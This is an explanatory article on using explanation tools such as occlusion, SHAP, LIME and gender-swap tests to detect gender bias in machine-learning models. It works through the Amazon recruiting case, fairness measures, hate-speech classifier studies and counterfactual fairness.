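# Finding gender bias with explanation tools before a system is trained or deployed, and the limits of removing gendered words from data

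## Bias, gender information and explanations: the basic notions

A machine-learning model learns from past examples, and if the people who made the decisions in those examples favoured men over women, the model's predictions may favour men too. Explanation tools help developers find out what a model used to make a prediction. Developers can run them before a system goes live, so they are one way to catch gender bias early. A well-known case of such bias is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then abandoned.

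*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people who knew the project, describes programs that Amazon had been developing since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon's team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. The company had received these résumés over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the scores for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. Résumés lost points for containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and so did graduates of two all-women's colleges.

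Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms, but Dastin's sources said the models might still find other discriminatory ways to sort people. The models gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed and favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Few people would think to include those two in a list of gendered words. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, both because of bias and because the models recommended unqualified people, almost at random. The company told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations. This account relies on anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot check how much any one word counted.

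### Gender information, reliance and disparity

The Amazon case involves three facts that need separate names: the résumés contained clues to gender, the models used some of those clues, and women got worse results.

*Gender information is* anything in the data that can be used to predict gender better than chance. It is of two kinds. *Explicit gender indicators* are words that state a person's gender, such as a first name, "she" or "Mr". *Proxies* are words or features that correlate with gender without stating it, so a model can use them in gender's place. "Executed" was a weak proxy. *Reliance* is how much a model's prediction depends on gender information. *Disparity* is a difference between groups in the model's results, such as in its error rates or the share of people it selects.

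Withholding gender from a model guarantees little, because other features can act as proxies for it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these proxies "redundant encodings". In the extreme case, some calculation *g* recovers gender *z* exactly from the other features *x*, so that *z* = *g*(*x*). Any rule *f*(*x*, *z*) that uses gender can then be replaced by *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)), which makes the same decisions without ever receiving gender. Spotting a proxy can take outside knowledge. In the United States, for example, a zip code stands in for race, but *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (2020) notes that recognizing this requires some knowledge of the history of housing. People also disagree about what counts as a proxy. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that nearly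 every feature in common use correlates at least partly with some protected group, and that employers may have legitimate reasons to use even a strongly correlated one, such as education.

Gender information, reliance and disparity often occur together, but none of them guarantees the others.

A model can have access to gender information without relying on it. Suppose an employer's files give applicants' first names, but the model uses only the results of a typing test, on which women and men do equally well. Anyone can infer gender from the files, yet changing a name changes no score. Information encoded inside a model may also go unused. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, argue that recovering group membership from a model's internal activations does not by itself explain unfairness, because features that the task needs may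 simply correlate with the group. Finding out whether a model actually uses what it encodes is a separate problem, which Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, considered unsolved for medical images. For language models, *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023) similarly argues that biased associations and unequal performance are independent in theory, and reports no obvious correlation between the usual measurements of the two.

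Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) give an example of reliance without disparity in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, using 2,000 invented job applicants. The women had five years of experience on average and the men eleven, the women had longer hair, and past hiring had depended on experience alone. The researchers trained a model with a method that pushes the hiring rates of women and men together without giving the model gender as an input. The model used hair length instead. Women's hiring rate was about 105 per cent of men's, so a check of hiring rates would have passed the model. But it rejected several short-haired women with more than twelve years of experience, and accepted some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them the job. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found something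 similar in deep neural networks. Networks required to select groups at equal rates separated people by the protected attribute in their last internal layer, even where the attribute was not an input.

Disparity can occur without reliance on gender information. Suppose a model sees only an aptitude score, and the scores of women and men have the same distribution, so nobody could guess gender from them. Fifty of 100 women pass, as do 50 of 100 men. But the test predicts job performance well for men and badly for women. Of the 50 qualified men, 45 pass, while only 30 of the 50 qualified women do. The model therefore rejects 20 qualified women and five qualified men, although it has no gender information to rely on. Something similar happens with COMPAS, a score used in American courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The version that Corbett-Davies and Goel examined does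 not take gender into account. In Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60 per cent of the time, so the score overstates women's risk. Including gender in the model would have made it more accurate for women.

Real models are seldom so easy to classify. In the hair-length data, a rule that uses only experience hires far more men. By the definition above, the rule relies on gender information, because experience predicts gender in that data. But experience was also the only factor in past hiring, and it would still be useful if every applicant were a woman. An explanation tool can show that a model used experience, but deciding whether that is gender bias requires a judgement about the job.

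Statistics on results, however good, cannot fully replace explanations, as Hardt and colleagues proved with two invented populations. In one, the most accurate score combines a feature such as a driving record with group membership itself, or with a surrogate like the language spoken at home, so it profiles people by group. In the other, the most accurate score is income alone, which does not profile people by group because income directly determines who repays a loan, even though it differs between the groups. Score, group and outcome have the same joint distribution in both populations, so any test that uses only those quantities must produce the same result for both scores. Adding the features to the test does not help much unless someone knows what they mean.

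### Three measures on one table

Suppose a model scores each of 100 women and 100 men between 0 and 1 and shortlists those who score high enough. The last column shows how far each person's score moves, up or down, when only the stated gender changes.

| Group | People | Shortlisted | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified women | 40 | 30 | 0.10 |
| Unqualified women | 60 | 6 | 0.05 |
| Qualified men | 60 | 54 | 0.10 |
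| Unqualified men | 40 | 6 | 0.05 |

The *selection-rate difference* compares the shares of women and men whom the model selects, whatever their merits. Here it selects 36 per cent of the women and 60 per cent of the men, a difference of 24 percentage points. A difference of zero goes by the name of demographic parity. American employment practice often uses the ratio instead, and under the "four-fifths rule" a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The ratio here is 0.6. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, computed such ratios for nine language models of the time, using résumés from which software had removed names and other personal details. The ratios for gender ran from 0.85 to almost 1, while those for race fell as low as 0.64. (The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and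 were comparing the models with its product.)

The *true positive rate gap* is the difference between the shares of truly qualified women and men that the model correctly classifies as qualified. It does so for 30 of 40 qualified women, or 75 per cent, and 54 of 60 qualified men, or 90 per cent, so the gap is 15 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues call a gap of zero "equal opportunity". Much of the research on Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies that models sort by occupation, uses this measure.

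*Individual unfairness* is how much the model's output for one case changes when only the stated group changes. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, compute it as the absolute difference between the score for the original text and the average score for versions that name the other groups. With two groups, there is only one other version. Averaged over the 200 people in the table, individual unfairness is (40 × 0.10 + 60 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.05) / 200, or 0.075. This measure detects reliance on the stated gender but not on proxies, so a model that rewarded the word "executed" and ignored names would have an individual unfairness of zero.

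The measures can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. In the table, 40 per cent of the women and 60 per cent of the men are qualified. A perfect model would shortlist exactly those people, with no true positive rate gap but a selection-rate difference of 20 points. To shortlist 50 of each, the model would have to add ten unqualified women and drop ten qualified men. It would then shortlist every qualified woman but only 83 per cent of the qualified men. A better model could not avoid this because, as Parikh and colleagues set out, when selection rates are equal, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their shares of qualified people, here 20 points. They observed the conflict on a Dutch benchmark dataset after removing some of one group's positive cases to widen the difference. Stripping group information from the model's internal activations cut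 the selection-rate difference from 30 points to 1 but raised the gap in error rates from 5 points to 31.

Individual unfairness can also fall while group measures get worse. Wang and colleagues trained a hate-speech classifier on extra copies of comments with the group words swapped. For race, average individual unfairness fell from 3.17 to 0.50, which on its own would look like a success. But the gap in false positive rates between comments about Black and white people grew from 0.5 to 5.9 points, and the gap in false negative rates grew from 10 to 18 points.

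### Where in development one can look

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, follow a system from data collection to deployment. Four points in this process matter most for finding gender bias, and each adds something to examine.

| Stage | What exists | What a developer can study |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset collected | Texts and labels, sometimes people's gender | Gender information; differences in the labels |
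| Model trained | The model, its internal activations, its output for any input | Reliance |
| Held-out test | Predictions for labelled cases kept out of training | Disparity |
| Live use | Real applicants, and staff who act on the output | Disparity among the people the system actually meets |

Testing a model on held-out data can miss bias if the test labels are biased too. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague whose model rates few women as suitable for a job also collects more data on women, but his model does not improve, because its labels come from human assessors who underrated women. Testing on the same kind of data would not have revealed the problem, since the model's output would be compared with the same biased ratings. Test results also may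 not hold in live use, because the people the system is used on may not resemble those in the test data.

Explanation tools cannot be applied directly in the top row of the table, because they account for a model's output and there is no model before training. A developer can study the dataset itself, or train a small trial model and explain its output in the hope that the real model will behave similarly, though no established theory supports that hope. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, observe that practitioners measure bias after training and cannot yet predict from a dataset what bias a model will show. Their example is an image generator that should show women in a given profession as often as women actually work in it. Matching the share of women in the training images to their share of the profession does not produce that result.

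"Before training" here means that a dataset exists but nobody has yet trained the model on it. *Pretraining*, by contrast, is the first large training run of a language model on general text. A company that plans to train a pretrained model further on its own résumés is still before training in this sense, but it already has a model to examine, and Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that bias from pretraining persists through such further training.

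Once a model exists, its behaviour can be explained in several ways. Feature attribution scores how much each input word or feature contributed to a prediction. A swap test runs the model on two versions of an input that differ only in their gender indicators and compares the outputs. Internal reading means looking for gender in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Ranking training examples identifies those most responsible for a behaviour. Finally, a language model can be asked for its reasons, but these may lack *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what drove the output. Wang and colleagues found such stated reasons less reliable than feature attribution for detecting biased predictions.

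## Scoring which words and features drove a prediction

The simplest feature attribution method is *occlusion*, which means deleting a word, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. A large change after deleting "she" suggests that the model relied on gender.

Suppose a model sorts biographies by occupation and receives the sentence "She trained in Boston and operates on children at her clinic." It gives "surgeon" a probability of 0.60. The invented figures below show the effect of deleting one word at a time. A word's score is 0.60 minus the probability without it, so a negative score means the word lowered the probability of "surgeon".

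| Deleted word | Probability of "surgeon" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| operates | 0.25 | +0.35 |
| children | 0.66 | −0.06 |
| She | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| her | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Boston | 0.60 | 0 |

Deleting one word at a time can badly understate a model's reliance on gender, because biographies usually state gender several times. Suppose that deleting both pronouns at once raises the probability to 0.72, which means that together they lowered it by 0.12. Occlusion gave them only 0.01 each in this table because, whichever pronoun was missing, the other still stated the person's gender.

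### Gradients, LIME and Shapley values

Occlusion needs a separate run of the model for every word. Gradient methods are usually much faster because a single backward pass through a neural network yields the gradient, which is how fast the output would change with a slight change in each input number. *Gradient times input* multiplies each of these rates by the input number. In a linear score, a feature with a weight of 3 and a value of 8 gets 24, which is exactly what it adds to the score. In a deep network, the rate holds only close to the actual input, and it can be almost zero even when removing the word would change the output a lot. *Integrated gradients* reduces this problem by averaging the rate along a path from a neutral reference input to the real one.

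Language models represent each word as a list of hundreds of numbers. Gradient methods give each number a score, so researchers have to choose how to combine these into one score for the word. The mean keeps the direction of the effect, but positive and negative scores cancel out. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, measures only size. For example, scores of 3 and −3 have a mean of 0 and an L2 norm of about 4.2.

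LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only a model's outputs. The program makes thousands of copies of a text with random words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model *g* to the results by minimising

Σ π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

where *f*(*z*) is the real model's output for copy *z*, and the weight π(*z*) is larger for copies that resemble the original text. The linear model uses only a few words, and each word's coefficient is its score. Some copies lack both "She" and "her", so LIME can pick up part of the joint effect that occlusion misses. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on classifiers that they had built to use at most ten words per text, and it recovered more than 90 per cent of those words. The copies are random, however, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points to this sampling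 as a source of uncertainty in the scores.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them to machine learning under the name SHAP. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set *S* are known. With *M* features in all, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

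φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the change in output when *i* joins the set. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over every order in which the features could arrive.

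The two pronouns, "She" and "her", show how this works when the rest of the sentence stays fixed. The probability of "surgeon" is 0.72 with neither pronoun, 0.61 with either one alone and 0.60 with both. Adding "She" first lowers the probability by 0.11, and adding it second lowers it by 0.01. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −0.06. "Her" has the same value, and together they account for the full change of −0.12.

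Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores sum to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Computing the values exactly takes a lot of computation because even thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so software usually estimates them. Lundberg and Lee's *Kernel SHAP* estimates them using LIME's procedure with a particular set of weights for the copies.

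All these methods require researchers to decide how to represent a word's absence. Deleting "She" leaves a broken sentence, while replacing it with "He" measures the effect of swapping the word rather than removing it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that researchers should report theirs. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Methods can also favour certain words or positions regardless of what the model does. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports that the method whose explanations differed most from the others was also the most biased in this way.

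### Splitting a gap between groups

Because Shapley values add up to the prediction, their group averages add up to the gap between groups. The arithmetic is easiest for a linear score with independent features. Lundberg and Lee give the value of feature *i* in that case as its weight times its distance from the average, *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − E[*x*ᵢ]). Averaging this over men and over women and subtracting one from the other removes the overall average, which leaves

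gap = Σ *w*ᵢ × (men's mean of feature *i* − women's mean of feature *i*)

Suppose an employer scores applicants as 3 × years of experience + 10 × unbroken career, where unbroken career is 1 for people who never took a career break and 0 for everyone else. Men average 8 years of experience and 0.9 on unbroken career, while women average 7 years and 0.6. The average score is 33 for men and 27 for women, a gap of 6 points. Experience contributes 3 × (8 − 7) = 3 points, and career breaks contribute 10 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 3, or half the gap, even though gender is not an input. The employer can now ask whether an unbroken career is really as informative about an applicant as three and a third years of experience.

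This splits the gap in average scores. The gap in selection rates may not split in the same proportions, because it also depends on how many people in each group fall just above or below the threshold.

The same approach works for non-linear models. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a guide to the software, demonstrates it on simulated borrowers whose true risk of default did not depend on sex. When the simulation under-reported women's income, a model rated women as riskier, and the split correctly attributed the gap to reported income. In a harder case, the simulation under-reported both women's job history, which made them look riskier, and their defaults, which made them look safer. The errors cancelled out, so the overall gap was too small to measure, but the split still showed two opposite effects, one through job history and one through a shopping score that correlated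 with sex. Women who had not shopped at the brand behind that score got worse credit scores than they should have.

The model had used the shopping score, which had nothing wrong with it, as a proxy for sex to reproduce the false default labels. When no feature correlated with sex, the same false labels produced no gap. The guide therefore suggests adding sex as an input, only for diagnosis. In the simulation, this moved the shopping score's entire share of the gap to sex and left job history's share unchanged, which separated label errors from feature errors. But no way of splitting the gap can show whether women's lower reported income is a recording error or a real difference in pay, because both produce the same result.

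### Correlated features

Experience and unbroken careers are probably correlated, since people who take breaks accumulate fewer years of work. When features are correlated, how SHAP splits credit between them depends on which version the software uses. *Interventional* SHAP fills in unknown features with values from other people at random. *Observational* SHAP uses values typical of people who share the known features, so it fills in less experience for someone with a known career break. For the employer's linear score, the interventional version still gives 3 points to each feature, but the observational version may give them different amounts.

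Interventional and observational SHAP differ most over a feature that the model does not use. Suppose the score is simply 10 × unbroken career, with a gap of 3 points, and an auditor includes gender in the analysis although the model never receives it. Interventional SHAP gives all 3 points to career breaks and none to gender. Under observational SHAP, learning that an applicant is a man raises the expected score from the overall average to the men's average. Gender therefore accounts for all 3 points if it is added before career breaks and for none if it is added after. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 1.5 points.

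Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in American health data. They trained a model to predict death within five years without using body mass index. Observational SHAP still gave body mass index some importance, because it correlates with features the model did use. They suggest this could help reveal when a model implicitly depends on a sensitive feature its developers left out, although a plain correlation analysis can also find proxies.

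They prefer the interventional version for explaining a particular model's decisions. In an experiment on loan data, they replaced each applicant's highest-scoring features with the average, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they chose the features by interventional scores. That version also has a weakness, because random filling can create people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years of experience. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates how such cases can lie far outside the training data, where the model's output may mean little. A claim that career breaks explain half of a gap is therefore incomplete without the name of the version used.

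### A test on hate-speech classifiers

Using attribution to find bias assumes that a high score on a group word signals unfair treatment. Wang and colleagues tested this on models that classify online comments as toxic or not. Each comment referred to one group: Black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews. The researchers left out comments with slurs, because slurs are reasonable evidence of toxicity. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and prompted three small chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

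They then scored the words with 16 variants of 11 attribution methods, including occlusion, several gradient methods, Kernel SHAP and attention weights, which measure how strongly a network links words internally. They did not use LIME. For each comment, they defined *sensitive-token reliance* as the score of the group word with the largest absolute score. In the biography above, the occlusion scores for "She" and "her" would give a reliance of −0.01, even though the pronouns together lowered the probability by 0.12.

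Sensitive-token reliance helped identify biased predictions. The researchers correlated it with individual unfairness, the change in output when the comment names a different group. They calculated the correlations separately for each group and predicted label, then averaged their absolute values. The table gives some of the correlations for race.

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring sign | 0.66 | 0.26 |
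| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44 per cent of the variation in unfairness, and one of 0.32 for only about 10 per cent. Scores like these can help a developer decide which comments to check first, but a low score does not show that a prediction is fair. The mean did much worse than the L2 norm. Wang and colleagues think this is because the mean depends on getting the direction of each word's effect right.

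Methods that scored well on standard faithfulness tests were not necessarily the best at finding bias. One such test masks the words with the highest scores and measures how much the prediction changes. DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the network, was the most faithful method on BERT, but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. Attention was far less faithful, but its correlation was 0.62. Faithfulness tests cover every word in a comment, whereas finding this kind of bias depends on only a few words.

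The pattern was similar for gender and religion, and in a smaller test on the sentiment of tweets. It hardly changed when the researchers cut their list of 222 words per gender to a few pronouns. But reliance and individual unfairness both cover only words that name a group explicitly, so a classifier that penalised a proxy for the group could still score well on both. Anyone with a list of such words can also swap them and measure individual unfairness directly. With two groups, swapping takes one extra run of the model per comment, while occlusion takes one per word. Attribution is more useful when swapping words is hard, or when the developer wants to know which word mattered.

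The researchers also asked language models to judge 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions about comments that mention race. In one version, the judge assessed whether the prediction relied on bias. In the other, it listed the five words that had mattered most, and the researchers flagged the prediction if a group word was among them. For comparison, they flagged the half of predictions with the highest gradient scores. If a method works, the flagged predictions should be much more unfair than the rest.

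| Method | Flagged | Unfairness if flagged | Unfairness if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |

The gradient method separated the predictions almost perfectly on average, while every judge left considerable unfairness among the predictions it did not flag. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 predictions, and these were fairer than the others. Both judges were open models from 2025, so a stronger model might do better. Wang and colleagues also left out models that reason step by step before answering, because attribution methods assigned most of the importance to the reasoning and little to the comment. This is a large gap, since many newer models work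 this way.

Attribution scores may also help people spot bias. In a small study, annotators looked at the scores for 48 predictions and rated from 1 to 5 how far each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with actual individual unfairness at 0.43 with unsigned occlusion scores, 0.34 with signed occlusion scores, and 0.40 with attention. The correlation was only 0.12 with gradient times input using the L2 norm, which annotators found the easiest to interpret. These differences are uncertain with only 48 examples, but they suggest that an explanation can be easy to read without helping much in spotting bias.

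### Choosing a model and training a fairer one

Finding biased predictions within one model was easier than comparing models. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each trained model and four of each chat model, most of which used some method of reducing bias. They ranked the versions by average reliance, measured on validation comments separate from the test set, and checked the ranking against individual unfairness on the test set. They also ranked the versions by individual unfairness on the validation comments. No attribution method consistently matched this direct measure, which gave a perfect ranking for the chat models.

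The direct measure is the same quantity that the researchers wanted to predict, computed on different comments, so only chance differences between the two sets can change the ranking. Attribution scores are a less direct guide, and their relation to unfairness can change from one model to the next. Within a single model, a score of 0.3 on "Muslim" may usually go with more unfairness than a score of 0.1. But methods that reduce bias can also change the scores, so 0.3 in one model may go with less unfairness than 0.1 in another. Attribution also often took more computation. Occlusion, for example, took about four seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B. However, neither method predicted better than chance which model would have the smallest group gaps in accuracy or error rates on the test set.

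An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They trained two classifiers to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and removed many misleading words before training the second. The first was right on 94.0 per cent of held-out posts and the second on 88.6 per cent. But on websites about the same two subjects, the first was right on 57.3 per cent and the second on 69.0 per cent. LIME showed that the first relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. Non-experts who compared explanations of the two classifiers were good at choosing the one that did better on websites.

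The held-out posts had the same headers as the training posts, so relying on the headers improved accuracy on both. Wang and colleagues ranked models automatically, and their validation data had no comparable flaw. Explanations probably help most in choosing a model when the validation data share the faults of the training data and someone who knows the subject can recognise a bad reason for a prediction. Hiring data can share a fault in this way if past assessors underrated women.

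Attribution scores also proved useful during training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = task loss + α × average reliance on group words

A larger α makes the penalty stronger. They chose α by balancing accuracy against a measure of fairness on validation data. In BERT, a penalty that used integrated gradients reduced the racial gap in false negative rates from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell from 79.0 to 78.0 per cent. But the racial gap in false positive rates rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even in the version they tuned to reduce that gap. Across all methods, the most consistent benefit was a smaller gap in false negative rates.

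Combining a penalty on gradient times input with training on extra copies of comments in which group words were swapped worked better than either method alone. For gender, average individual unfairness was 0.49 with the extra copies, 0.55 with the penalty, and 0.001 with both. This measure does not account for proxies.

Penalising the scores might lower them without reducing the bias. Wang and colleagues checked for this by looking again for biased predictions in BERT models trained with penalties. Occlusion and most L2 methods worked about as well as before, but attention became much less useful, especially when the penalty had also used attention. A developer who trains a model with one kind of score should therefore audit it with another.

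### Do biased models have biased explanations?

In *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020) proposed that unfairness in a model should show up in its SHAP values, and they restated common fairness criteria as conditions on those values. For demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, the SHAP value of the protected attribute should be close to zero. For equal opportunity, the attribute's SHAP values should be distributed similarly among qualified people in each group.

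They tested the idea on data from COMPAS, the American reoffending score, with race as the protected attribute. They had no access to COMPAS itself, so they trained a stand-in model on the data and gave it race as an input. The average size of the SHAP value for race was 0.05, compared with 0.01 after they shuffled race at random. This shows that race helped the stand-in predict COMPAS scores, but not that COMPAS itself uses race.

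The employer's score from earlier is a counterexample to the proposed test for demographic parity. Gender is not an input, so its interventional SHAP value is zero, yet men score 6 points more on average. Observational SHAP would attribute part of the score to gender, which fits the hypothesis better. The test can also fail in the opposite direction. If the employer added 6 points to every woman's score, the gap in average scores would disappear, but gender would have a large SHAP value.

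In the hate-speech results, predictions from the same model tended to be more unfair when group words had higher scores. This is a narrower claim than the original hypothesis, which would require comparing models. Across models, the relationship was too unreliable to identify the fairest one.

Even for individual predictions, how well these scores reveal bias depends on the tool and the data. Ruggeri, Dethise and Canini (2023), in *On Detecting Biased Predictions with Post-hoc Explanation Methods*, trained neural networks to predict people's income and credit standing, then looked for predictions that changed when they swapped the person's sex. They found 386 in the income data. SHAP values could identify these predictions, but LIME could not, and neither could Anchors, which lists the features that most influenced a prediction. On hate speech, by contrast, Kernel SHAP was among the weakest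 methods. In the income data, the SHAP value for weekly working hours was the most informative, so an auditor who looked only at the value for sex could have missed the bias. None of the three tools could identify cases in which the model treated similar people differently.

Ruggeri and colleagues caution against using explanations to guarantee fairness. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that explanations made with access only to a model's outputs cannot reliably certify that the model is fair. A developer could also tamper with the explanations. Sarpong and Commey cite several demonstrations that manipulation can produce almost any set of attribution scores while barely changing the prediction.

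## Changing the stated gender and comparing the results

A swap test compares a model's outputs on two versions of a text that differ only in their gender indicators, which directly measures the model's reliance on those indicators. If the model selects a résumé headed "Anna Keller" for an interview but rejects the same résumé headed "Adam Keller", the name caused the difference.

Researchers tested employers this way long before they tested models. A few small British studies sent out matched applications from 1970 onwards. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) reports a much larger American experiment, in which the researchers answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Half had names that sounded white, such as Emily Walsh, and half had names that sounded African American, such as Lakisha Washington.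 Résumés with white-sounding names received about one callback for every ten sent, and those with African American-sounding names about one for every 15. The researchers assigned the names at random, so differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap.

A name can suggest race and social class as well as gender. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names from birth records and asked people in Chicago what race each one suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are common among African Americans, because many people did not identify them as African American names. They also checked whether employers might be reacting to social class, and found little relation between callbacks for a name and the education of mothers who chose it. Swap tests on models need similar care, because replacing "Emily" with "Jamal" changes both the apparent gender and the apparent race.

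In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) used this method to test seven older language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Using 120 real résumés, they asked each model separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay. On average, the models were about 14 per cent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. But five of the seven recommended lower pay for women, with a gap of under 3 cents on the dollar when the researchers pooled all industries. A developer who asked only about hiring would have missed the pay gap.

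For yes-or-no decisions, it helps to count the changes in each direction. Suppose a model screens 1,336 résumés twice and accepts 60 of them only under a woman's name and 20 only under a man's. The net advantage for women is 40 out of 1,336, or 3 percentage points, but 80 decisions changed, or 6 per cent of the total. If the name had no systematic effect, random variation would split the 80 changes about evenly, and a split of 60 to 20 would be extremely unlikely.

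### Changing a text and changing a person

A swap test shows how the result would change if the text used the other gender's words, but not how it would change if the person had the other gender.

The employer from the previous section, who scores applicants as 3 × years of experience + 10 × unbroken career, shows why. Anna Keller has seven years of experience and took a career break, so she scores 21. Changing her name to Adam leaves the score at 21, because the formula ignores names. If Anna had been a man, she might have skipped the break and had eight years of experience, for a score of 34. She might also have taken the same break anyway. The résumé doesn't show which would have happened. The swap test finds no effect of gender, even though men at this firm score 6 points more on average.

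Answering the question about the person requires a causal model, which specifies how gender affects careers and everything else on a résumé. Under *counterfactual fairness*, a criterion that relies on such a model, a prediction is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) object in *PreCoF* that the causal assumptions cannot be tested and that nobody knows the true causal relations in most datasets.

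Some philosophers and legal scholars think the problem goes beyond missing knowledge. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) argues that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If, for instance, a society's expectations about childcare are part of what it means to be a woman there, nobody can change Anna's sex while holding those expectations fixed. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that counterfactual methods may require an incoherent theory of what social categories such as race are.

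Swap tests partly escape this objection. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, stress that they change identity words in a text and leave people's actual identities alone. In their version, a classifier *f* passes if

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ ε

for every text *x* and every swapped version *x*′, where ε is the largest difference the developer will tolerate. Whether a model passes is a matter of fact that requires no theory of gender. One of their models fails badly: it gave "Some people are gay" a 98 per cent chance of being toxic, and "Some people are straight" 2 per cent.

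The same objection applies to calling the difference discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the word both describes an act and condemns it, so a causal finding cannot establish discrimination without a moral account of what is fair. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that this matters a great deal in court, where researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with illegal unequal treatment. Even for texts, equal outputs are not always right. Garg and colleagues give the pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult, so a good toxicity classifier should score them differently.

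### The smallest change that reverses a decision

A swap test shows whether changing the stated gender changes the decision. A *counterfactual explanation* instead starts from the decision and gives the smallest change to the case that would reverse it, such as "You would have received the loan if your income had been $2,000 higher."

Goethals and colleagues use these explanations to find two kinds of bias. To find direct bias, they train a model with gender as an input and look for rejected people whose outcome would change if only their gender changed. They tested this on American census data from 1994, with a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Changing only the stated gender would have given the higher prediction to 13 women and one man.

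To find proxy bias, they remove gender from the data and train the model again. For each rejected person, a program changes one attribute at a time to other common values and records which changes reverse the decision. The measure, also called PreCoF, is

PreCoF(*j*) = share of rejected women for whom changing attribute *j* reverses the decision − the same share for rejected men

They illustrate it with ten invented pupils. A model predicts that a pupil will fail if the pupil attends School 2 or has a low IQ. The model does not use gender, but it predicts that four of the five girls and three of the five boys will fail.

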